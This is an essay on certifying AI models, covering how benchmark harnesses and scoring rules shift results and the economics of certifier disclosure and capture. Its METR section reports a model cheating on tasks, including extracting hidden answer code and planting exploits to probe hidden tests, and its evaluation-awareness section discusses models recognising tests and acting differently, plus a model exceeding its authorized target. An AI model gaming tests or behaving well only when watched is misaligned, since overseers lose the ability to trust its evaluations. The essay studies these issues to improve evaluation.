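A single result can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. In September 2026, one model received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in one condition and 99.9 per cent in the other.

The two conditions used different harnesses, the software that shows the model each turn of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between turns the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condense the history when it grows too long.

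| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6. The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

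In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its experiment clearly shows that the official test elicited the model's abilities weakly. Anyone who had used the lower score to certify that Sol couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have mistaken a limitation of the harness for a limitation of the model.

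ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because a buyer comparing two companies' models needs the same test for both. A buyer who wants to know what Astra can do with its maker's own tools needs the score obtained with those tools. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

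A certificate for either result would have to name the exact model, the reasoning effort, the set of games, the harness and what it lets the model remember. It would also have to explain that the score measures how few actions the model needs compared with people, so 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that Astra finished that share of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses. For the hospital, the equivalent detail might be whether the certifier tested the medicines model with a drug database attached.

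### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra's results varied because the testers changed the equipment. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary just as widely, even though they come from a single set of test runs, because METR could count some attempts in more than one way.

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

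Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
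|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers drop those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Depending on the method, its time horizon could be shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer.

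None of the three rules is neutral. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for something other than the ability being tested. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, where it needed data most.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. A certificate that gave only "11.3 hours" would correctly report the result of METR's usual method but badly mislead readers about how much METR knew. To avoid this, a certificate would have to give all three estimates with their intervals, the definition of cheating, the share of attempts affected, and the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats.

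METR still reached a more modest conclusion. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Anyone certifying that conclusion would have to disclose that part of the evidence came from the developer.

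### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and there is good evidence that current models have it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores measure only what models can do when asked directly, not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

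Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews some of it. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this in 2025, so it is at least possible. But Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

Counting such statements isn't enough either. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that they rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that this model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could still often identify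 them. He agrees with the company that this isn't distorting the results much, but suggests that it could later.

In at least one case, the problem prevented an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote. The refusal does Apollo credit, because a certifier's favourable verdicts are more believable if it is willing to withhold a verdict.

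Evaluation awareness does little to undermine a "can" claim, because a model can't solve a problem just by knowing it is being tested. It mostly affects "cannot" claims and claims about conduct. For example, OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0 per cent of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48 per cent for Sol "without production safeguards". OpenAI specified the safeguard condition only for Sol. A certificate would have to specify it for both models and report whether Astra could tell that the situation was artificial.

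METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which would at least show readers how far to trust a result that finds no misbehaviour.

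### Version, conditions and expiry

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If a hospital's supplier does this in March, a certificate from January describes a model the hospital no longer uses. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company that runs it, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. The certificate should include these details too, so the hospital can check that it is buying what the certifier tested.

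A certificate can become outdated even if the model stays the same. About a month after METR's report, OpenAI tripled Sol's score on the public puzzle games without retraining the model. A certificate that a model can't do something holds only until somebody finds a better way to use it, whereas a demonstrated ability remains true of that version in that set-up.

| Claim | What puts it out of date | When the certificate should lapse |
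|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | A new version, a compressed copy or different settings | When any of these changes |
| The model cannot do X | Better prompts, tools or training methods | After a few months, or sooner if a new method raises scores on similar tests |
| The safeguards hold | New attacks, or changes to the filters | After any change, or when somebody publishes a successful attack |
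| The company follows its practices | New staff, new deadlines or a revised policy | After a year, or when the company rewrites the policy |

How long a certificate should last is a matter of judgement, but an expiry date alone would be too crude. METR's condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that there be no risk-critical changes, is a better template because it specifies the kinds of event that would require a new assessment. Usually only the developer can notice such an event, so the certificate should require the developer to report it.

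### Is evaluation science ready?

Many evaluators doubt that their methods can support a certificate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step from a single model to a system of several adds new sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

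Official guidance is also at an early stage. The International Network's document mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, most of the special problems of systems that act on their own, and the interpretation of results. The AI Security Institute says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will turn to agentic abilities next. So a certifier can follow an agreed international method for the first of the four claims, but for very little of the rest.

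Other evaluators, and sometimes the same ones, reply that imperfect evidence can still support a limited claim. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems game their tasks, they are not pursuing long-term goals beyond those tasks.

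The sceptics are right to object to the claim that a model is "safe to deploy", and probably to any unqualified claim that it "cannot" do something. Their objections are much weaker against a claim that a named version, with stated settings and a drug database attached, gave the wrong dose in 3 of 2,000 unseen questions, which a certifier can establish today. Whether that result helps the hospital depends on the questions. The hospital's own pharmacists should help write them, because a certifier working from a textbook might leave out children's doses.

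## How much a fee-paid certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that has counted 3 wrong doses in 2,000 answers could truthfully publish that figure, turn it into a grade, or publish only the word "certified". Suppose for now that the certifier never lies, which sets aside the ways a client might corrupt it. Suppose also that it charges developers a flat fee and wants to earn as much as possible. It will then publish whatever earns it the most, and the most profitable certificate may hardly help the buyer.

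### The label that earns most

The best-known result of this kind is Lizzeri's. Suppose that the running example has a single certifier, which can measure quality at no cost.

If the certifier charges a fee f and publishes exact quality, developers certify models with quality above 2f, as with any costly certificate. A share 1 − 2f of developers pay, so the certifier earns f(1 − 2f) averaged over all developers. This is highest at a fee of 1/4, where half the developers certify and the certifier earns 1/8 per developer.

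Suppose instead that the certifier publishes only whether a model reaches a pass mark p. Models that pass sell for (1 + p)/2 and the others for p/2, so a pass is worth 1/2 to a developer whatever p is. The certifier can therefore charge 1/2, and it sells more passes when p is lower.

| What the certifier publishes | Fee | Developers who buy | Certifier's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 1/4 | 50% | 1/8 |
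| Whether quality reaches 0.6 | 1/2 | 40% | 1/5 |
| Whether quality reaches 0.5 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/4 |
| "Certified", with no pass mark | 1/2 | All | 1/2 |

In the last row, the certifier doesn't have to test anything. Every developer buys the label, so buyers learn nothing from it and pay the average of 0.5 for a labelled model. The developers pay all of that to the certifier.

Exact reports earn the certifier less than the empty label because they are worth different amounts to different developers. When uncertified models sell for 0.25, an exact report is worth 0.70 to a developer whose model is worth 0.95 and 0.30 to one whose model is worth 0.55, but both pay the same fee. The empty label is worth the same to every developer, so the certifier can charge its full value with a single fee.

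Developers pay for the label because buyers assume that a model without one has quality 0. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, point out that this belief is correct if only the developer of the worst model goes without a label. They call this kind of certification parasitic, since developers pay only to avoid being mistaken for the worst among them. Bribery wouldn't change the outcome either. The working paper *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) observes that a producer has no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

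The arrangement depends on what buyers believe. If they thought a missing label meant nothing, they would pay 0.5 with or without a label, and no developer would buy one. Both outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, and the calculation above assumes the one the certifier prefers. *How to Sell Hard Information*, in which sellers don't initially know their own quality, assumes the outcome the certifier likes least. According to Asseyer and Weksler, the certifier's best choice is then a noisy test with a continuum of possible scores.

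If half the hospitals ignore a missing certificate, as in the earlier example of credulous buyers, an unlabelled model sells for 0.25 on average, so the certifier can charge only 0.25 for its empty label and earns 0.25. Credulous buyers also make developers less willing to pay for exact reports, which would now earn the certifier at most 1/12, so the empty label is still at least three times as profitable.

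### When some models do harm

An empty label stops working if too many models do more harm than good. Suppose quality ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0, where a negative number means that the model does a hospital more harm than good even if it is free. Without certification, buyers pay nothing and nobody gains from the market. A label that every developer could buy would be equally worthless.

The certifier now has to learn something about the models. If it certifies those worth at least p, certified models are worth (1 + p)/2 on average, and uncertified models have a negative average value, so hospitals refuse them. The certifier can charge (1 + p)/2 to a share (1 − p)/2 of developers and earn (1 − p²)/4. It earns the most when p is 0. It then reveals only whether a model is worth at least 0, charges 1/2, and earns 1/4. This is the entire gain available, because half the models are worth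 having and their average value is 1/2.

Exact reports would again earn the certifier 1/8, at a fee of 1/2. Developers with models between 0 and 1/2 wouldn't pay that fee, so hospitals would get only the best quarter of all models. The total gain would be 3/16. When a monopolist sets the fee, the crude label therefore produces a larger total gain than the exact report, though all the extra money goes to the certifier.

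This minimal standard is the general form of Lizzeri's result, and the empty label is the special case in which no model is harmful. Hospitals learn which models to avoid, but can't tell a model that is barely worth having from an excellent one.

### What competition changes

A certifier whose fee leaves developers with nothing attracts rivals. In the earlier example, where quality ranges from 0 to 1, suppose a newcomer offers exact reports for 0.1. Every developer with quality above 0.1 would rather pay that and keep the rest of the model's value than buy the label and keep nothing. Only the worst tenth of models still carry the label, which is now worth 0.05. If further rivals push the fee towards zero, almost every developer buys an exact report. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure. In this example it does so by unraveling, because the better developers abandon a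 vague label just as they would abandon silence.

This requires fees to fall close to zero. If an exact test costs 0.2, developers below 0.4 remain uncertified even under fierce competition. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, which may also keep fees well above cost.

Competition can also reduce disclosure, because clients choose certifiers partly for how much they keep private. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives the example of the College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance test. In 2009 it began letting students choose which of their scores to send to universities, as the rival ACT had long done. Stanford's head of admissions asked whether the College Board was thinking of students or of its market share.

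Farhi and colleagues find the same tendency in a perfectly competitive industry where certifiers charge nothing. The certifiers still keep rejections secret, because a seller who might fail prefers a certifier that won't disclose the failure. An AI developer choosing between two equally good evaluators has the same reason to prefer the one that lets it keep a bad result secret.

### When developers can improve their models

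So far we have assumed that each model's quality is fixed. But developers decide how much safety work to do, and they have no reason to do any if every model gets the same label.

Suppose a developer can spend 0.2 on safety work that raises the value of its medicines model to buyers from 0.4 to 0.8. Buyers who see no evidence assume the developer hasn't done the work, and pay 0.4. A label that any model could get wouldn't change that assumption, so developers would pay nothing for it. A label reserved for models worth 0.8 raises the price by 0.4, which covers the safety work and leaves up to 0.2 for the certifier. Even a certifier that cares only about profit would therefore inspect the models.

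The certifier still wouldn't serve every developer that could improve. Suppose the safety work costs half the developers 0.35 instead of 0.2. The certifier could sell to all of them for 0.05 or to the half with lower costs for 0.2, which earns it twice as much. Half the models then stay at 0.4, although improving them would be worth more than it cost. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) similarly finds that a certifier improves both buyers' information and sellers' incentives, but that quality remains lower than if buyers could see it for themselves. It also finds that the certifier's best policy can take many forms, from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. A vague certificate may therefore give developers as much reason to improve as a detailed one.

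Haupt, Immorlica and Lucier (2023) are more optimistic in *Certification Design for a Competitive Market*. In their model, producers choose a quality level and then buy from a menu of certificates, each guaranteeing a different minimum quality. More efficient producers buy more demanding certificates. A profit-seeking certifier may offer an inefficient menu, but its entry never reduces the combined welfare of everyone else in the market.

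This result differs from Lizzeri's, in which developers lose everything to the certifier, because the two theories have different starting points. Lizzeri's developers were already selling their models for 0.5, which the certifier could take. In Haupt and colleagues' market, producers who can't prove their quality have no reason to spend money on it, so a new certifier has little to take. Haupt and colleagues conclude that a regulator only needs to make sure an acceptable set of certificates is available, if necessary from a public body, and doesn't need to keep profit-seeking certifiers out.

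### When developers don't know their own quality

Lizzeri also assumes that developers know how good their products are. Three later theories relax this assumption in different ways, and in each one information goes missing for a different reason.

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), the seller chooses a test before learning anything about its product. The test may produce no result the seller can show, and buyers can't tell this from a failure the seller is hiding. They learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result.

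Suppose this happens to half of all tests in the running example, and that developers can choose any pass mark. As in Dye's model, a model whose developer stays silent sells for about 0.41. A developer therefore wants to prove that its model is better than 0.41 whenever it is. A higher mark would leave some of these models without a pass, and a more detailed result wouldn't raise the average price. So developers choose a pass/fail test with a mark of 0.41.

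A mark of about 0.62 would give buyers more information, removing about a quarter more of their uncertainty as measured by squared error. Models just above 0.41 are much closer to those whose sellers stay silent, which average 0.41, than to the other models that pass, so grouping them with the other passing models is misleading. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a minimum standard. They also find that a monopoly certifier would set a higher mark than sellers would, but would test fewer products.

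In an extension of the theory, sellers have some private information before they choose a test. Those with good news may pick a harder test to set themselves apart. A hospital can therefore learn something from a developer's choice of test, even before it sees the score.

In Asseyer and Weksler's model, the certifier sets the fee, and sellers can keep a product if the price is too low. They assume that nobody knows the product's quality at first, that buyers can't see who has taken a test, and that certification costs the certifier something. Under these assumptions, a less precise test can leave the market better informed.

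Suppose again that a developer can get 60 per cent of a model's quality by keeping it for its own use. An untested model is then worth 0.3 to its developer on average. If the certifier sells an exact test, its best fee is 0.245, and 82 per cent of developers pay it. Those with results below 0.3 hide them and sell their models uncertified for 0.3. Because developers pay partly for the chance to hide a bad result among the untested models, the certifier doesn't want every developer to buy the test. If they all did, buyers of models would treat a missing certificate as proof of a terrible result.

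Now suppose a regulator requires a coarser test that gives exact results only above 0.6 and reports everything else as "below 0.6". Models in the lower group are worth 0.3 on average, so their developers lose nothing by selling them. The certifier now does best by charging 0.2 and selling to everyone, if its own costs are low. Measured by squared error, the coarse test removes 78 per cent of buyers' uncertainty, compared with 64 per cent for the exact one.

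Asseyer and Weksler see this pattern in real markets. Only about half of American municipal bonds carry a finely graded credit rating, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96 per cent of the American dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the theory without testing it.

Celik and Strausz study sellers who know only the probability that their product is good. In their main example, a product is worth the square of that probability, because a more confident buyer also buys more of it. For example, a hospital that is fairly sure a medicines model is good might use it on six wards instead of two.

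When buyers know only the average, the market is worth 1/4. The certifier can raise this to 1/3 without running a test by offering the same empty certificate at many prices and publishing each developer's choice. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of its model pays 0.81, and one that is 30 per cent sure pays 0.09. Buyers infer the developer's confidence from the price it paid. The developer ends up with nothing whichever price it picks, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Celik and Strausz show that adding a very small amount of testing would make honesty strictly better.

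A conclusive test of every model would raise the total to 1/2. But developers who expect to fail would pay almost nothing for it, and a more confident developer could buy the same test at their price. To prevent this, the certifier would have to leave the confident developers more money, so in this example it prefers not to test at all. If information is more valuable, so that a product is worth the cube of the probability, developers who are more than 75 per cent sure get a conclusive test and the rest get a partial one.

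Celik and Strausz conclude that a monopoly certifier fully reveals what the seller knows but provides too little new test data. They suggest minimum standards for testing but warn that these could discourage sellers who expect poor results. Their conclusion depends on the certifier charging a flat fee and being unable to check directly what the seller knows. A certifier that could charge only for good results would test everything perfectly, though regulators often forbid such fees because they encourage manipulation.

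### Which theory fits AI developers

The answer depends on the claim. For claims about what a model can do, Celik and Strausz come closest to describing what the developer knows. The company selling the medicines model may have tested adult doses thoroughly but have only a hunch about rare drug interactions. Even large developers keep discovering what their own models can do, as OpenAI did when it retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games.

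For such claims, the main risk is that nobody runs a good enough test. Requiring certifiers to publish everything wouldn't solve this. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra lasted four days, so full disclosure would have covered only four days of work. A release schedule could explain the short test just as well as the theory does. Still, the short test suggests that requiring a minimum amount of testing would help buyers more than requiring a longer certificate.

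Celik and Strausz's theory fits AI less well in other respects. An evaluator with enough access can read the developer's test results, so it doesn't have to infer the developer's confidence from what the developer buys. Developers can also often choose who tests a model and for what, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' theory. If they can also keep quiet about failures, that theory fits better, and it predicts tests that are too easy.

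Lizzeri's assumption is much more plausible for claims about a company's conduct. The developer of the medicines model knows whether it investigates every wrong dose that customers report. A certifier can find out from the incident log, but might publish only that the company "follows its safety policy". The hospital should ask how many reports the company failed to investigate, because the certifier probably knows and may have no commercial reason to disclose the number.

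Many of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits, so these theories of fee-maximising certifiers don't describe them exactly. But they too may have reasons to publish less than they know.

### Good reasons to publish less

Even a certifier that only wants to inform the public may do better with coarse grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show this in *Coarse Grades*, assuming that applying takes a developer time and trouble worth c. With exact grades, developers whose models fall below 2c again stay away, and buyers learn very little about them. A coarser scheme groups middling models with better ones, which makes applying worthwhile for the middling models' developers.

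The best scheme in the running example is what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading. The certifier publishes exact scores above 2c and only a "pass" for scores between c and 2c. The table shows the share of buyers' uncertainty, measured by squared error, that remains under each scheme.

| Cost of applying | Exact grades | Honours grading | Pass mark at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 25% |
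| 0.25 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 51% | 13% | 25% |

When applying is cheap, exact grades do almost as well as honours grading and far better than a pass mark. When applying is expensive, only a fifth of developers apply for an exact grade, and a pass mark does twice as well. The results also depend on how quality is distributed. If most models are good, exact grades may attract no applicants at a cost where a pass mark still works, because proving that a model is slightly better than its rivals is worth much less than avoiding the failing group.

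Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental, health and social labels in OECD countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. They acknowledge that governments may be more likely to require labels where quality is easy to measure. Websites that review products without the maker's permission also tend to publish detailed scores. The same seems true in AI, where ARC Prize reports its benchmark scores to a tenth of a per cent.

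More surprisingly, secrecy about rejections can also help buyers. Suppose half of all models are excellent and worth 1, half are decent and worth 0.4, and no developer knows which kind it has. A demanding certifier passes only excellent models, and an easy one passes both kinds. Neither charges a fee, but a developer that fails and applies again loses a tenth of its model's price because of the delay.

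If rejections are secret, every developer tries the demanding certifier first. Only models that have already failed once then get the easy certificate, so it sells for 0.4. Developers earn 0.68 on average, and hospitals can tell the two kinds apart.

If rejections are public, a developer can go directly to the easy certifier and show that it has never been rejected. That earns it 0.70, so every developer does the same, and hospitals can no longer distinguish an excellent model from a decent one. Farhi and colleagues describe this pattern, in which requiring sellers to disclose rejections helps sellers and can leave buyers less informed. The problem arises only when sellers can choose an easier certifier, so a regulator could avoid it by requiring the demanding test.

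The remaining reason to publish less is to keep secrets from attackers and competitors, but this justifies withholding only the details that would help them. For example, a certifier can leave out the prompts that defeated a safeguard and still report how often attempts to defeat it succeeded.

An outsider can't easily tell why a label is so coarse, because a non-profit trying to attract applicants and a monopolist maximising its fees might use the same one. The number of rejections would help to distinguish them, since a label that no applicant has ever been refused may be close to the uninformative one in Lizzeri's model. A certifier can publish that number without naming any applicants.

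### Pass mark, grades or full report

A pass mark is the best choice when all buyers face the same yes-or-no decision and need roughly the same quality. It is easy to understand, and many developers will apply for it. But its usefulness depends almost entirely on how high it is set, and certifiers and developers both have reasons to want it too low. Once a model has passed, its developer also has no reason from the pass mark to improve it.

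Grades are better when buyers have different needs. Suppose again that models are free and that supervising one costs the hospital 0.6. Supervision costs a small clinic only 0.3, because it uses the model for simpler questions. Every model has a certificate. The table shows how much each buyer gains per model on offer.

| What the certificate shows | Hospital's gain | Clinic's gain |
|---|---|---|
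| Whether quality reaches 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.245 |
| Whether quality reaches 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| Three grades, divided at 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.245 |
| Exact quality | 0.080 | 0.245 |

With a single pass mark of 0.3, the hospital accepts every model that passes, including many that leave it worse off. With a single pass mark of 0.6, the clinic misses models that would have suited it. Three grades serve both buyers as well as exact scores would, because neither would act differently if it knew that a model scored 0.83 rather than 0.75. Grades also give developers more than one target. They are most useful when their boundaries match decisions buyers really face, so buyers should help set them.

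Full reports are most valuable when readers need information that a single scale can't capture. Staff on a children's ward want the error rate for children's doses, and a regulator may want to know whether the same model could help a poisoner. A report can also explain uncertainty that a single grade would hide, such as the differences between METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Full reports take skill to read, may reveal secrets, and can discourage voluntary applicants with middling results. Compulsory certification removes the last problem, so a regulator that requires it has less reason to accept a bare pass. If certification is voluntary, a hospital could reasonably accept a grade for a model that only drafts appointment letters, but insist on the full report for one that calculates doses.

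## How certifiers are bent towards their clients

The certifiers discussed so far might disclose very little, but they never lied. Economists call a certifier "captured" when it misreports in return for money, repeat business or access. For example, a captured certifier might count 30 wrong doses in the medicines model's answers but report only 3 because the developer rewards it for doing so.

Clients rarely capture a certifier by paying it a bribe. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, notes that Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, received no direct bribe but allegedly got lucrative other work. A certifier may also skip the inspection to save money. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had run 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease.

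### When honesty pays

In Strausz's model, buyers trust a certifier until they catch it issuing a false certificate, and then never trust it again. The certifier therefore compares a bribe today with all the profit it would lose from next year onwards. If d is the value today of a dollar due in a year, the certifier stays honest when

d/(1 − d) × yearly profit ≥ the best bribe.

If the best bribe is worth five years' profit, a certifier will refuse it only if its discount factor, d, is at least 5/6. A certifier that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year values its future at ten years' profit, so it refuses. If it discounts by 25 per cent, perhaps because it doubts it will stay in business, that value falls to four years' profit and it accepts.

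The largest bribe a developer would offer depends on the certifier's fee. Suppose that in the running example one developer comes to market each year and the certifier charges 1/4 for an exact report. An uncertified model then sells for 0.25. A false report of perfect quality would raise the price to 1, so a developer would pay up to 0.75 for it. The certifier earns an average of 1/8 a year, so the bribe is worth six years' profit, and the certifier will refuse it only if d is at least 6/7. If the developer has to pay indirectly, such as through consulting work that is worth half as much to the certifier as it costs the developer, the bribe is worth only three years' profit.

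A certifier that charges less is easier to bribe. At a fee of 0.1, the certifier earns 0.08 a year and a false report is worth 0.9, or more than eleven years' profit. Sharing the market has a similar effect, because two certifiers that each charge 1/4 and serve half the developers have half as much to lose, while the bribe stays the same. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. He also suggests that the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting may have made capture more likely, because it reduced the future profits that an auditor would lose by lying. This argument leaves out that consulting contracts also gave clients a convenient way to pay for a favourable audit.

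The same reasoning explains why outside certifiers exist. A developer could build its own reputation for honest announcements, but if ten developers take turns launching one product a year between them, each waits ten years for its next sale. A developer will then be honest only if d is at least 0.96, whereas the certifier, which deals with all ten, needs only 0.86. With two developers, each needs only 0.82, and the certifier no longer has an advantage. The most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies that launch them often, so an outside certifier may have little more at stake than the developers.

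### Few clients, large launches and slow discovery

An important client can influence a certifier without a bribe by threatening to leave. Suppose a client accounts for 40 per cent of a certifier's profit and will go elsewhere after an honest report. The certifier is then certain to lose 40 per cent of its future profit if it reports honestly, but if it lies it loses all of that profit only if buyers find out. Lying is therefore more profitable if the chance of being found out is below 40 per cent. With fifty equally profitable clients, that chance would have to be below 2 per cent. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model would face much the same pressure even if it charged nothing, because the developer could withdraw access.

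A larger launch increases the bribe a developer could offer without increasing the certifier's profit. If a model will earn $500 million in its first year, a bad report that delays it by a month would lose the developer about $40 million. For a certifier that makes $2 million a year, a bribe of that size would equal twenty years' profit. The certifier would need a d of more than 0.95 to refuse it.

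The condition also assumes that buyers discover every false certificate by the following year. The table shows what happens when buyers are slower or miss some, for a certifier that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year.

| False certificates that buyers discover | When they discover them | Future profit at risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | After one year | 10 years' worth |
| All | After five years | 6.8 years' worth |
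| One in three | After one year | 3.3 years' worth |
| One in three | After five years | 2.3 years' worth |

A bribe worth five years' profit fails in the top two rows and succeeds in the bottom two. False certification is likely to be hard to discover in AI. By the time a hospital notices a pattern of wrong doses, the developer may have replaced the model, and the certifier can truthfully say that it tested a different version. A false claim that a model cannot help a poisoner might be discovered only after a poisoning, if at all.

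Buyers must also care about the error once they discover it. The policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient certifier, because they don't bear all the harm a model could do. The hospital would suffer from wrong doses, but it would lose much less if somebody elsewhere used the same model to write malicious software. A certifier that is careless about that second risk might therefore keep the hospital's trust.

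### Why a vaguer certificate can be harder to corrupt

A certifier can reduce the temptation to bribe it by revealing less. If it reports only whether a model's quality reaches 0.5, models that pass sell for 0.75 and the rest for 0.25. A false pass is worth 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a false report of perfect quality. As we saw earlier, the certifier also earns more from pass-or-fail reports than from reporting exact quality, so the bribe falls from six years of the certifier's profit to two.

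*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that vague certificates can help keep a certifier honest even if it earns no more from them. In the paper's model, a product is either good or worthless, and the producer can spend money to make a good one more likely. Suppose a good product is worth 1 and half of all products are good. A certifier that identifies every good product charges 1/2 for each one, so it earns an average of 1/4 per product. The producer of a worthless product would pay up to 1 for a false certificate, four times that average.

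The certifier could instead give its top mark to two-thirds of good products, chosen by lottery, and a lower mark to everything else. Products with the lower mark are worth 1/4 on average, and the certifier can charge every producer that much. It earns the same as before, and producers have the same reason to invest. But a producer who offers a bribe of 1 pays it instead of the 1/4 fee, so the certifier gains only 3/4 by accepting, or three years' profit.

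This works only because buyers can recognise a false top mark. If the lottery sometimes gave the top mark to a worthless product, buyers couldn't tell bad luck from bribery, and Pollrich and Wagner find that honesty would then be harder to sustain than under full disclosure. To use their argument for a simple pass mark, an AI certifier would have to show that the hospital could tell when a model that passed should have failed. If the pass mark were 0.5 and the model were worth 0.45, the hospital probably couldn't tell.

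### Shopping for the best honest result

A developer can get a misleading certificate without corrupting any certifier, by hiring several and publishing only the highest result. This is called certifier shopping. Suppose three certifiers measure the same model and their random errors average zero. The highest result will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. If the model's true quality is 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the published result will average 0.685. The bias grows with the number of measurements.

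| Unbiased assessments | Average error of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |

As with a developer's own tests, buyers can correct for the bias only if they know the number of attempts.

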